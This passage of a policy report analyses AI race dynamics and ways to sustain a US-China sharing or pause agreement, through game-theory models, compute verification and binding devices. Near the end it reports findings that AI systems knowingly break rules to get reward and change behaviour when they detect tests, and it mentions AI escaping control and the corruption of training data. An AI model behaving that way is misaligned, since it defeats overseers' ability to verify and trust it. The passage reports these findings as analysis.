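This holds when δ is at least one half. Slower detection raises the threshold. If the other country takes L months to notice, the country that breaches gets 7 a month for L months, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1/2. δ then has to be at least 0.89 for a six-month delay and at least 0.94 for a one-year delay.

Now suppose that a breach also has a chance q of winning everything, which would be worth 10 a month forever. Complying is then at least as good only if:

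10q + (1 − q)(7 − 2δ) ≤ 6

If q is 10 percent, δ has to be at least 0.72. If q is 20 percent or more, no δ below 1 is high enough. When a breach is certain to win, the country is choosing between 10 a month and 6 a month. Caring more about the future raises the value of both in the same proportion, so patience can't protect an agreement from such a breach.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

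In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI development to a safe pace without government intervention. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g below 1.

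A disaster that ends both firms' profits for good is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the risk doesn't fall as that firm moves further above it. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up. When a firm progresses at full speed, its own profit grows at a rate α and its rival's shrinks at a smaller rate β.

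The firms can race, or they can pace, which means advancing together at speed g, exactly along the threshold. A strategy is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by changing its own strategy while the other keeps to it. Whether racing or pacing is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the model's changing risk.

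| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

The lower cutoff is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the firms would rather race together. The upper cutoff is how much faster a firm's profit grows if it races instead of pacing, whatever its rival does. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows down.

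In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, and both firms would prefer to pace. The leader waits if it expects its rival to pace after catching up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races at once, because that is worth 0.3448 and waiting is worth 0.3396. Two pairs of firms facing the same danger could therefore behave in opposite ways because they expect different things of each other.

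Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing then has little advantage over pacing. More patient firms also have more reason to pace when the hazard rises with distance, because they care more about the greater dangers later in a race.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead in return for safety. It slows down until the follower catches up, and then they advance together. If the safety threshold is too far behind, the leader would have to wait too long, so it prefers to race forever.

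### Capabilities that rivals can't see

AI companies often use their best systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Once deployed, the capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to produce both profit and risk. A firm that races in secret gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't erase that lead.

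When the hazard is between the two cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the settings above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the formula gives a longest workable lag of 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, in arbitrary units of time. The firms can therefore tolerate a lag about seven times as long in the more dangerous case. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing with any lag.

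Firms may therefore gain by committing to reveal progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an outside evaluator, such as METR, in a company to track its internal research, which would shorten the lag before rivals learn of its progress.

They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But their model assumes that a lead raises profits only gradually and never lets one firm dominate the other, so no single breach is decisive. States that fear a rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage might not accept the same agreement.

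### How long a pause can last

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* studies two countries that agree to pause capability research while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumes capability research, it needs the same 12 months as before to catch the paused leader. The leader's response window is those 12 months minus the time the leader needs to restart.

The gap in capability doesn't change during the pause, but Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months after a year of compliance and to 5.7 months after two years.

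To find out when the shrinking window ends cooperation, Gan gives each country the following payoffs:

- 2.5 if both comply
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side doesn't respond in time
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other side breaks out

If the other side discovers a breakout in time, it restarts and both are back in the race. If the chance of timely discovery is p, a breakout is worth 3.2(1 − p) + p, which is no better than complying when p is at least 32 percent. Halving the time available for discovery doubles the monitoring needed to keep p the same.

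Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed price, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs exactly that much when the follower would take 6.89 months to catch up, which Gan calls the critical window. The catch-up time falls to this length at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost them more than they gain from cooperating.

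| Assumptions | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes compliance safer. In Gan's analysis, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6 and cuts the critical window to 5.44 months. With monitoring at half the cost, the date is month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a new breakout could succeed. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause, longer than any of these periods.

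The agreement can deter breakouts that would probably succeed. At a 32 percent chance of discovery, 68 percent of attempts would go unanswered. Even if the countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, about half of the attempts at the start of the pause would succeed. The agreement relies on each government judging that an attempt isn't worthwhile, so it offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds or values victory more than Gan assumes.

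The leader's threat to restart must also be credible. It is credible in the main example because racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and continuing to wait is worth only 0.6. But if a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, as it does in the scenario from which Gan takes the model's settings, the leader would rather keep waiting, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. About six months of safety research reduces the danger enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation then lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder case with a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain too little from cooperation to justify monitoring beyond month 0.1.

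Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. Yet in the model, if the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first. Being overtaken therefore matters only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead. The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to discover a breakout by the leader. If that window shrinks too, cooperation may end in month 12.4.

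A treaty can also give the other parties time to respond by requiring a country to announce its withdrawal in advance. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The requirement gives them no time to react if a country withdraws secretly.

### Equal rivals have less time

Sharing power makes the follower more like the leader. This gives the follower more to lose, and so less reason to break out of an agreement, but any added computing power also leaves the leader less time to respond if it does. In Gan's model, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

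The next table shows the steps in between. The left column gives the speed of the follower's own research as the share of the leader's computing power needed to reach that speed.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's computing power | Catch-up time at the start | Monitoring needed at the start, relative to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|---|
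| 1.7% (main example) | 12.0 months | 1 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 9.1 months | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 7.6 months | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 2.0 | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 months | 2.7 | Never |

The follower relies less on diffusion as its own research grows, and in the last two rows it doesn't use diffusion at all. This shift shortens its catch-up time so much because diffusion weakens as the gap closes, while the follower's own research speeds up as its computing power grows.

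If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts one of them ahead immediately. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter a breach, so agreement is possible only if a breakout needs a larger lead. Cooperation is supportable until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress to gain, but it is never supportable if that takes six months.

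Cheaper monitoring matters most in these cases. Halving its cost reduces the critical window to 3.45 months, which is short enough for an agreement to begin even when the follower is six months behind and has as much computing power as the leader.

Giving the follower more control over the outcome prolongs cooperation, while giving it more computing power shortens it. If the leader holds 60 percent of control, both under the agreement and after a contested race, cooperation ends in month 2.9. At 55 percent it lasts until month 10.8, and at 50 percent until month 18.9. The follower's gain from complying grows with its share, so it has less reason to gamble.

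Gan doesn't consider an agreement that gives the follower a larger share than it would win in a race, but the effect can be calculated from the same formulas. If a leader that would have 60 percent of control after a race agrees to an equal split, the critical window falls from 11.15 to about 7.2 months, and cooperation lasts until about month 17 instead of month 2.9. If the leader gives the follower 55 percent, however, the agreement fails from the start because the leader itself would break out.

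These results favour sharing control over the outcome but not the means to race. Yet the follower may believe in its share only if it has the strength to resist a breach, and that strength comes partly from computing power. A leader can offset extra computing power by holding back technology for longer. For a follower that doesn't benefit from diffusion, Gan calculates that the initial response window reaches 6.89 months only if the follower is at least:

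- 4.9 months behind with a quarter of the leader's computing power
- 7.3 months behind with half
- 11.6 months behind with the same amount

### What inspections can give away

Monitoring also exposes a state's secrets, a drawback that Gan leaves out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections under any arms control deal must be likely enough to reveal cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state could exploit what it learns. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the states will not reach a deal, even when both would gain from arming less.

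In Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. So the inspections never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits on German arms without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the building of large warships, which each state could count through its own spies. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

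The theory explains these cases better than a simple fear of cheating does, because states could have reduced that fear by admitting inspectors. The cases also suggest that an AI agreement is more likely to cover large data centres than the research inside them. Inspections carry a further risk for the leader, because whatever the follower learns about its methods could speed up diffusion.

AI is harder to separate from civilian life than warships are. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to limit the military uses of a technology without giving up its civilian benefits. The same data centre might be used to serve hospitals, design weapons and train a more capable model, so an inspector may need to know what its chips are doing as well as how many it has.

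States sometimes accept intrusive inspections. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) attributes some arms control to uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest.

### Verification methods in 2026

Verification is now a research field, but its methods are at very different stages. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into monitoring declared data centres, tracking newly made chips and finding undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect today's methods to be technically sufficient for the first two. Inspectors can shut down a monitored site if they have doubts, and tracking is easier because few companies can produce advanced chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

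Finding undeclared sites is the weakest part of detecting a breach, and it will become harder as the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has identified facilities holding only 15 percent of them, partly because it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, so their optimism about monitored sites doesn't show that states would admit inspectors.

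On-site inspections require no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, and notes that nuclear inspectors already combine visits with cameras, satellite images and records of materials. But visits require a lot of labour and don't provide continuous coverage. The strictest audits, which would include continuous monitoring and destructive tests of hardware samples, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established, but audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide as novel. It suggests using export controls, which already require checks on where chips are, as a trial for wider agreements.

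Some newer methods are designed to prove compliance while revealing less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster, without requiring rivals to trust the same processors. The record would be evidence of how a country used its chips, but other methods would be needed to establish whether that use was allowed.

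Cryptography can also help verify compliance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes systems that can prove, for instance, that an account holds enough money without revealing the balance. A developer might similarly prove that it had obeyed a limit without exposing its model. But according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), cryptographic proofs of an AI model's computations require so much extra computing that they work only for models of limited size.

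Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblower protections, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some aren't ready to use, and Scher warns that others may prove undesirable. This difficulty matters for a pause like the one in Gan's model, which requires countries to stop capability research altogether.

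Tests of AI systems also give one-sided evidence about a rival's strength. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models an agent that can conceal an ability but can't fake one it lacks. A test result therefore shows the minimum a system can do, but not the maximum. A follower can use tests to prove that it is a serious competitor, but a leader can't use them alone to prove that it has held back.

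Verification also gets harder over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Gan's model covers the growth of computing power during a pause, but better algorithms would shorten the response window further if research continued.

Barnett adds that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other states may have no way to confirm that it has deleted every copy. A follower that discovers a breach after the leader has finished training can resume racing, but it can't safely trust the leader's claim to have deleted the new model.

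## Ways to bind a leader to its promise

Detecting a breach protects a follower only if something then keeps the leader from profiting by it. Imperfect protection can be enough. In the earlier example, where the follower's chance of winning falls from 40 to 5 percent, a conflict now is worth 3.23 units to the follower. If it waits and the leader breaks its promise, the follower gets 0.5. If the leader promises 4 units, the follower does better to wait as long as it thinks the promise is at least 78 percent likely to hold. If the leader promises 5.25, the most it could give without doing worse than in a conflict, the threshold falls to 57 percent. But a more generous promise also gives the leader more to gain by breaking it.

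Gestures of good faith do little to make a promise believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a more modest promise than sharing power. In the paper's model, rivals learn nothing about a leader's intentions from a sacrifice it makes in advance, because a leader that planned to dominate them would make the same sacrifice to gain time. A sincere government may also change its mind once it has the power, or be replaced by one that never made the promise. A binding device therefore has to change what the leader can do after it has pulled ahead, or what it would lose by breaking its promise then.

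### The power to disable a rival's projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival AI project that seems likely to produce a decisive advantage or escape control. They expect the fear of sabotage to deter such projects, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack would have destroyed the attacker too. States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and finally to missile strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still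 reach it.

The United States and the Soviet Union had to work to maintain the Cold War standoff. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends similar understandings against fortifying data centres, as well as switches that would let the parties jointly turn off a dangerous project.

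Forethought applies this logic to sharing agreements. If the follower can disable the leader's projects, the leader needs a much larger lead before breaking the agreement is worthwhile. Stafford and Trager's pact requires a follower that is able to catch up, but this approach doesn't, so it could suit a follower with far less computing power.

The threat of sabotage works only if each side can see the other's projects and damage them, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes. The paper's precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's programmes. But Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built up its arsenal anyway.

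Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, and cite, among others, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. But they think either country might risk nuclear war to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

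The follower may also lose its milder options as AI advances. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better surveillance could make covert sabotage impractical. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

Even a credible threat of sabotage enforces only part of a sharing agreement. A follower might attack a data centre to stop a breakout, but probably not over a late payment. It could also use the threat to demand more than the leader promised.

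### Chips under another party's control

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes AI chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their permission to run. The proposal is aimed at smugglers and terrorists, but it could bind a leader if the follower had to approve each renewal. The chips would keep running until their permission expired, so the renewal period would have to be shorter than the response window. The leader would also have the chips and could try to disable this control, which Hendrycks and his co-authors don't claim is perfectly secure.

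At present China mostly depends on the United States, which can restrict its access to advanced chips, so this dependence does little to bind the United States to a promise. The supplier best placed to cut off the United States is in Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues note that the island's disputed status already raises fears of war between the United States and China.

Patell and Guest suggest using chips as a hostage. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A leader that deposits money will want it back at some point and can break its promise once the money is returned, but chips can stay abroad indefinitely because the leader can go on using them.

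In the earlier example, a leader that dictates terms gains 2.73 units by breaking the smallest promise the follower would accept. Losing chips worth 3 units would deter it if the host were certain to destroy them. If the leader had an even chance of recovering the chips by force, they would need to be worth about 5.5 units to deter it.

The leader would have to attack the follower and the host at the same time, which is harder than attacking the follower alone. But Patell and Guest warn that a deposit that seems large today may be trivial to a country made rich by AI, so they suggest increasing it as the leader's economy grows. The choice of host also matters, because a follower that held the chips could seize them for its own breakout.

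### One laboratory instead of two

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. If all frontier research took place there and both countries received every result at the same time, neither would have a separate lead. The leader would have no promise to keep later, because it would already be sharing as the technology developed.

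Forethought describes a broader version, in which rivals merge functions they now duplicate. Members of the European Union, for example, gradually merged their trade policies and competition regulation, and many also merged their currencies. One explicit goal was to make conflict less thinkable by making members depend on one another. But European states had decades to do this, while AI rivals might have only a few years.

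A joint laboratory prevents a separate lead only if neither country secretly runs its own laboratory using what its researchers learn at the joint one. Undeclared sites are the hardest for inspectors to find. If one partner withdraws, both keep the same knowledge. In Gan's model, equal rivals have the least time to respond to a breakout, so a failed joint laboratory could leave the two countries in more danger than before.

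Equal access to a model also does not guarantee equal power. Patell and Guest point out that AI built for ordinary research could help a country invent new weapons. Two countries with the same model could still race to put it to military use, and the one with more computing power and factories would have an advantage.

### An enforcer that both sides build

Forethought also suggests that the United States and China could build an impartial military force, run by AI systems bound to enforce the two countries' agreement. The traditional objection to a world police force is that any force strong enough to police the world would be the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought argues that this risk might matter much less with AI in command, because the two sides would design the AI's motives together and could, in principle, make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

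Such a force might restrain a leader even after the follower had become too weak to do so. But it would have to stay stronger than the leader, so the leader would have to keep sharing its newest technology with the force. If the leader stopped sharing, the force would have to act immediately, before the leader became too strong to restrain.

A malfunction would be very hard to correct, since the force would be stronger than either country. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might come to rule over states. The two countries could keep the power to shut the force down by joint decision, but a leader might then coerce a weak follower into agreeing to a shutdown.

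### AI systems that carry out the treaty

Each side could instead build the commitment into its own AI. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that follow their owner's instructions but check before acting whether a particular treaty allows the action, and refuse if it does not. The proposal builds on law-following AI, which *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes as plausibly desirable. If a leader's government and army relied on treaty-following agents, the leader would struggle to exclude the follower without the agents' help.

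*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in this proposal, which assumes that an AI can reflect on legal questions and reach a decision about them. Patell and Guest raise further problems with a similar idea, writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how developers want their AI to behave:

- Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. The leader has access to the weights of its own models.
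- A model that obeys the treaty might still help build a successor that doesn't. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to build a successor without the same limits, and developers don't know how to guarantee that.
- A model that resists attempts to remove its limits may also resist attempts to correct its mistakes.

AI could also be used to punish a breach. Forethought suggests systems programmed to retaliate even if their owner no longer wants to, like the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for nuclear war but able to match the response to the size of the breach. Such systems would make some otherwise empty threats credible. For example, in the version of Gan's model where a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to the follower's breakout. A system that automatically restarted the leader's research would remove that choice.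 But if the threat failed to deter the follower, the system would start the race that both sides feared.

Alternatively, each side could install a system that damages its own assets if it breaks the agreement. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation and compare it to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Under that deal, a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

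False alarms limit how severe the penalty can be. Suppose a system has a 70 percent chance of detecting a breach and would then destroy assets worth 4 units. The expected penalty is 2.8 units, just enough to deter a leader that would gain 2.73 from a breach. If the system also has a 2 percent chance each year of acting by mistake, the chance that this happens within 20 years is 33 percent. A rival might also fake evidence of a breach to trigger the system.

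Simpler limits would be harder to fool. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, but note that a machine may have difficulty determining who attacked first. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to detect its location.

### Would the AI obey, and could a rival check?

Treaty-following AI has to respect its limits even when breaking them would help it complete a task. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 reports from METR, OpenAI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward. The METR and OpenAI reports, both from August, are investigations of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

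If AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, states can't yet rely on them to stay within a treaty's limits. Those limits would have to hold even if a system's owner wanted to remove them. Such systems might also breach a treaty that their government meant to keep, and the other side could easily mistake the accident for a deliberate breakout. These reports don't prove that treaty-following AI is impossible, since they don't concern agents designed to follow a treaty.

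A rival would struggle to check whether the AI was reliable. According to Rendall and colleagues, frontier systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A model could therefore comply with the treaty during inspections and break it later. Patell and Guest add that the rival would need to know that the leader had not altered the model after the inspection and was not hiding other powerful models.

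*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using AI inspectors that examine code on site and report only whether a project complies, which would protect the leader's secrets. But both sides would have to trust the inspector. Forethought acknowledges a similar problem with AI that enforces its owner's promises, since the other side may be unable to verify what the system does.

Treaty-following AI is too unreliable in 2026 to ensure by itself that a leader keeps its promise. It could still slow a breach, because officials would first have to retrain or bypass the AI agents, and more people might notice.

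### Short terms and planned renewal

The parties could also promise less at a time. Forethought suggests a first agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commits the parties to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. Forethought argues that this provision may have made the treaty possible. A short agreement may also be enough for a follower that expects to catch up, since it needs protection only until it does.

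The drawback of a short agreement is that labs race for a stronger position before the renewal talks. In Gan's model of three competing labs, a short agreement might therefore slow development only a little. Suppose the labs pool only the fifth of the prize that arrives before renewal, and everyone expects the terms for the rest to follow each lab's chance of winning, so that the lab that is ahead gets better terms. The racing hurdle then falls only from 8.3 to about 6.8 percent a month. Pooling the whole prize permanently would lower it to 0.75 percent.

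The parties could agree that the old terms will continue if renewal talks fail, which would reduce the advantage of being stronger at that point. But something would then have to make the stronger party keep to those terms, so short agreements work better alongside another binding device, such as chips held abroad.

Forethought notes that rivals could combine several devices, and it is more hopeful than not that a sharing agreement could work. But it warns that officials may reject the AI-based devices as too strange or untested.

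| Device | Does it work before or after a decisive lead? | What must be verifiable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to disable the other's projects | Before; after only if the leader is still vulnerable | Where the projects are and how advanced they are | Attacking a nuclear power may not be a credible threat |
| Chips under another party's control | Before; after only if the leader still needs the chips | How many chips the leader has elsewhere, and whether the locks are intact | The leader may recover or replace the chips |
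| Joint laboratory | Before, by preventing a separate lead | That neither side has a secret laboratory | If it fails, it leaves two equal rivals |
| Jointly built enforcer | Both, if it stays stronger than the leader | Its strength and its loyalty to the agreement | Nobody may be able to correct it |
| Treaty-following AI | Both in principle, but not reliably with 2026 systems | How every powerful system behaves, and that none is hidden | The owner can retrain or replace it |
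| Automatic retaliation or self-punishment | Before; after only if the leader can't switch it off or withstand the damage | What triggers it and what it can destroy | False alarms and faked evidence |
| Short terms with renewal | Before only | Compliance during each term | The parties race to be stronger at renewal |

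## Who has to be given a share

So far, this report has assumed that the leader has only one follower to satisfy. A real arrangement may need to satisfy several, because any capable developer left outside can keep the race going. But promising shares gives others a reason to become followers.

### Why large coalitions are fragile

The economist Scott Barrett studied a similar problem in environmental treaties. A country that doesn't sign still enjoys the cleaner air that the signatories pay for. A developer outside an AI agreement also benefits when others lower the catastrophe risk, and it can keep competing for the prize.

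In Barrett's model, a coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through an example with ten identical countries. If a country cuts its own pollution by q and all ten together cut Q, its net benefit is:

10Q − 0.125q²

Outsiders consider only their own benefit, so each cuts 40 units. Each member cuts 40 units times the number of members, because members maximise their combined benefit.

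| Members | Benefit to each member | Benefit to each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The coalition stops growing at three countries because an outsider's benefit would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined. A member would get 4,600 whether it stayed or left. The three-country treaty achieves only 12 percent of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

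In another version of the model, where each further cut in pollution is worth less than the one before, many countries may sign. But when there are many countries in total, this happens only if full cooperation would achieve little more than they would achieve separately. Members can punish a country for leaving only by making smaller cuts themselves, and in a large treaty one departure gives them little reason to do so, so the punishment is too weak to keep a country that would save a lot by leaving. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reaches the same conclusion about large groups in a model where countries interact repeatedly and can't commit to punishments they would later prefer to renegotiate. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) notes that treaties can attract more members by requiring less of each.

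These results concern only membership. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) points out that economists in this field call a treaty self-enforcing when its membership is stable, whether or not the members would keep their promises.

Shares can make a larger coalition stable because only members receive them, whereas outsiders also benefit from cleaner air. In the FAO's example, a coalition of four would hold if each member received an extra benefit worth at least 600, while a coalition of all ten would need 12,600 each. Identical members can't provide this benefit by paying one another, so it has to come from something else, such as the leader's technology or part of the prize.

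An agreement between states might need only two members, the United States and China. In the basic model, both countries sign if there are only two. An agreement between companies would need many more members, since China alone has dozens of strong developers. Governments could reduce the number by signing on their companies' behalf.

Research on climate treaties also supports starting with a small group. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that limiting negotiations to the twenty or so largest emitters would help, even if the talks broke down into two or three competing treaties. But the group that matters in AI will grow if dangerous systems become cheaper to build.

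### How shares attract new contenders

Suppose a prize of 100 will be split equally among all recognised contenders, and becoming a contender costs 15. With six contenders, each receives 16.7, a net gain of 1.7. A seventh would reduce each share to 14.3, which is less than the cost of entering. Six therefore enter, and they spend a total of 90 to obtain shares of the prize.

A winner-take-all race could attract six equally capable contenders too, because a one-in-six chance of 100 is also worth 16.7 on average. But a developer with a 2 percent chance of winning would not pay 15 to race, though it would pay 15 for a sixth of the prize. An equal split therefore attracts weak contenders that a race would deter, as dividing the prize did in the entry experiment by Cason and colleagues.

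Some of the 90 would go toward things with other uses, such as data centres. The more serious problem is that new entrants can ruin the deal. In an earlier example, the leader needed at least 54 percent of the prize to prefer sharing to racing, but with six equal contenders it would get only 17 percent. If the deal then collapsed, six developers would be able to race instead of two.

Existing contenders may also change their behaviour before the talks, as Harstad describes in climate negotiations. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so it ends up with a smaller emission allowance than countries that invested less. Countries that foresee this invest less. If negotiators of an AI deal based shares on capability, developers would have the opposite incentive, to race harder before the talks began.

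One remedy is a cut-off date, after which new contenders receive nothing. The date should be in the past, since announcing a future date would start a rush to qualify. But a latecomer could still become dangerous, and the leader would then be tempted to make an exception. If others expected exceptions, the date would no longer discourage them.

The parties could instead tie shares to restraint, so that any party that trains a model above an agreed limit loses its share. Building the capacity to race would then cost 15 without earning a larger share. But it would be hard to decide who deserves payment for holding back, because a country that never intended to race would have reason to pretend that it did.

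If states that never raced also receive shares, they don't need to pretend to be contenders. In the earlier example, the leader can take 55 percent of the prize and the follower 25 percent, slightly more than each needs, leaving 20 percent to divide among twelve other states. Each of the twelve receives about 1.7 percent without spending anything, which is as much as a contender would gain from the equal split after paying to enter. This works only if becoming a contender doesn't entitle a state to a larger share.

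There is also a moral case for including these states. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that everyone has a right to share in the benefits of scientific advancement. Latin American delegates championed the provision because they thought economic development depended on access to science. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their human rights argument loses force once people's basic needs are met, though they also offer other arguments. The human rights argument alone therefore supports a minimum share for poor countries better than an equal split.

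### Would sharing strengthen an authoritarian rival?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states. In a passage quoted in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he proposes a strategy known as the "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, restrict its adversaries' access to chips and achieve military superiority. The coalition would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, and eventually to its adversaries if they stopped competing.

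The entente's offer to followers is closer to a buyout than to power sharing. A rival would receive benefits for giving up the race, but by then the coalition would be strong enough to take them back. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, defends the strategy and hopes that AI would also defeat censorship, so that Chinese people could bring about democratic reforms themselves. The Chinese government is unlikely to see an offer with that aim as a guarantee of its future power.

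Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the entente a "suicide race". He argues that China would race too, and that both sides would cut corners on safety at a time when developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He proposes that each country adopt safety standards in its own interest. The standards would allow "tool AI", his term for AI that people can control, and hold back AGI until its developers could show it was safe. Neither side would need a share of the other's gains, but both governments would have to be convinced of the danger.

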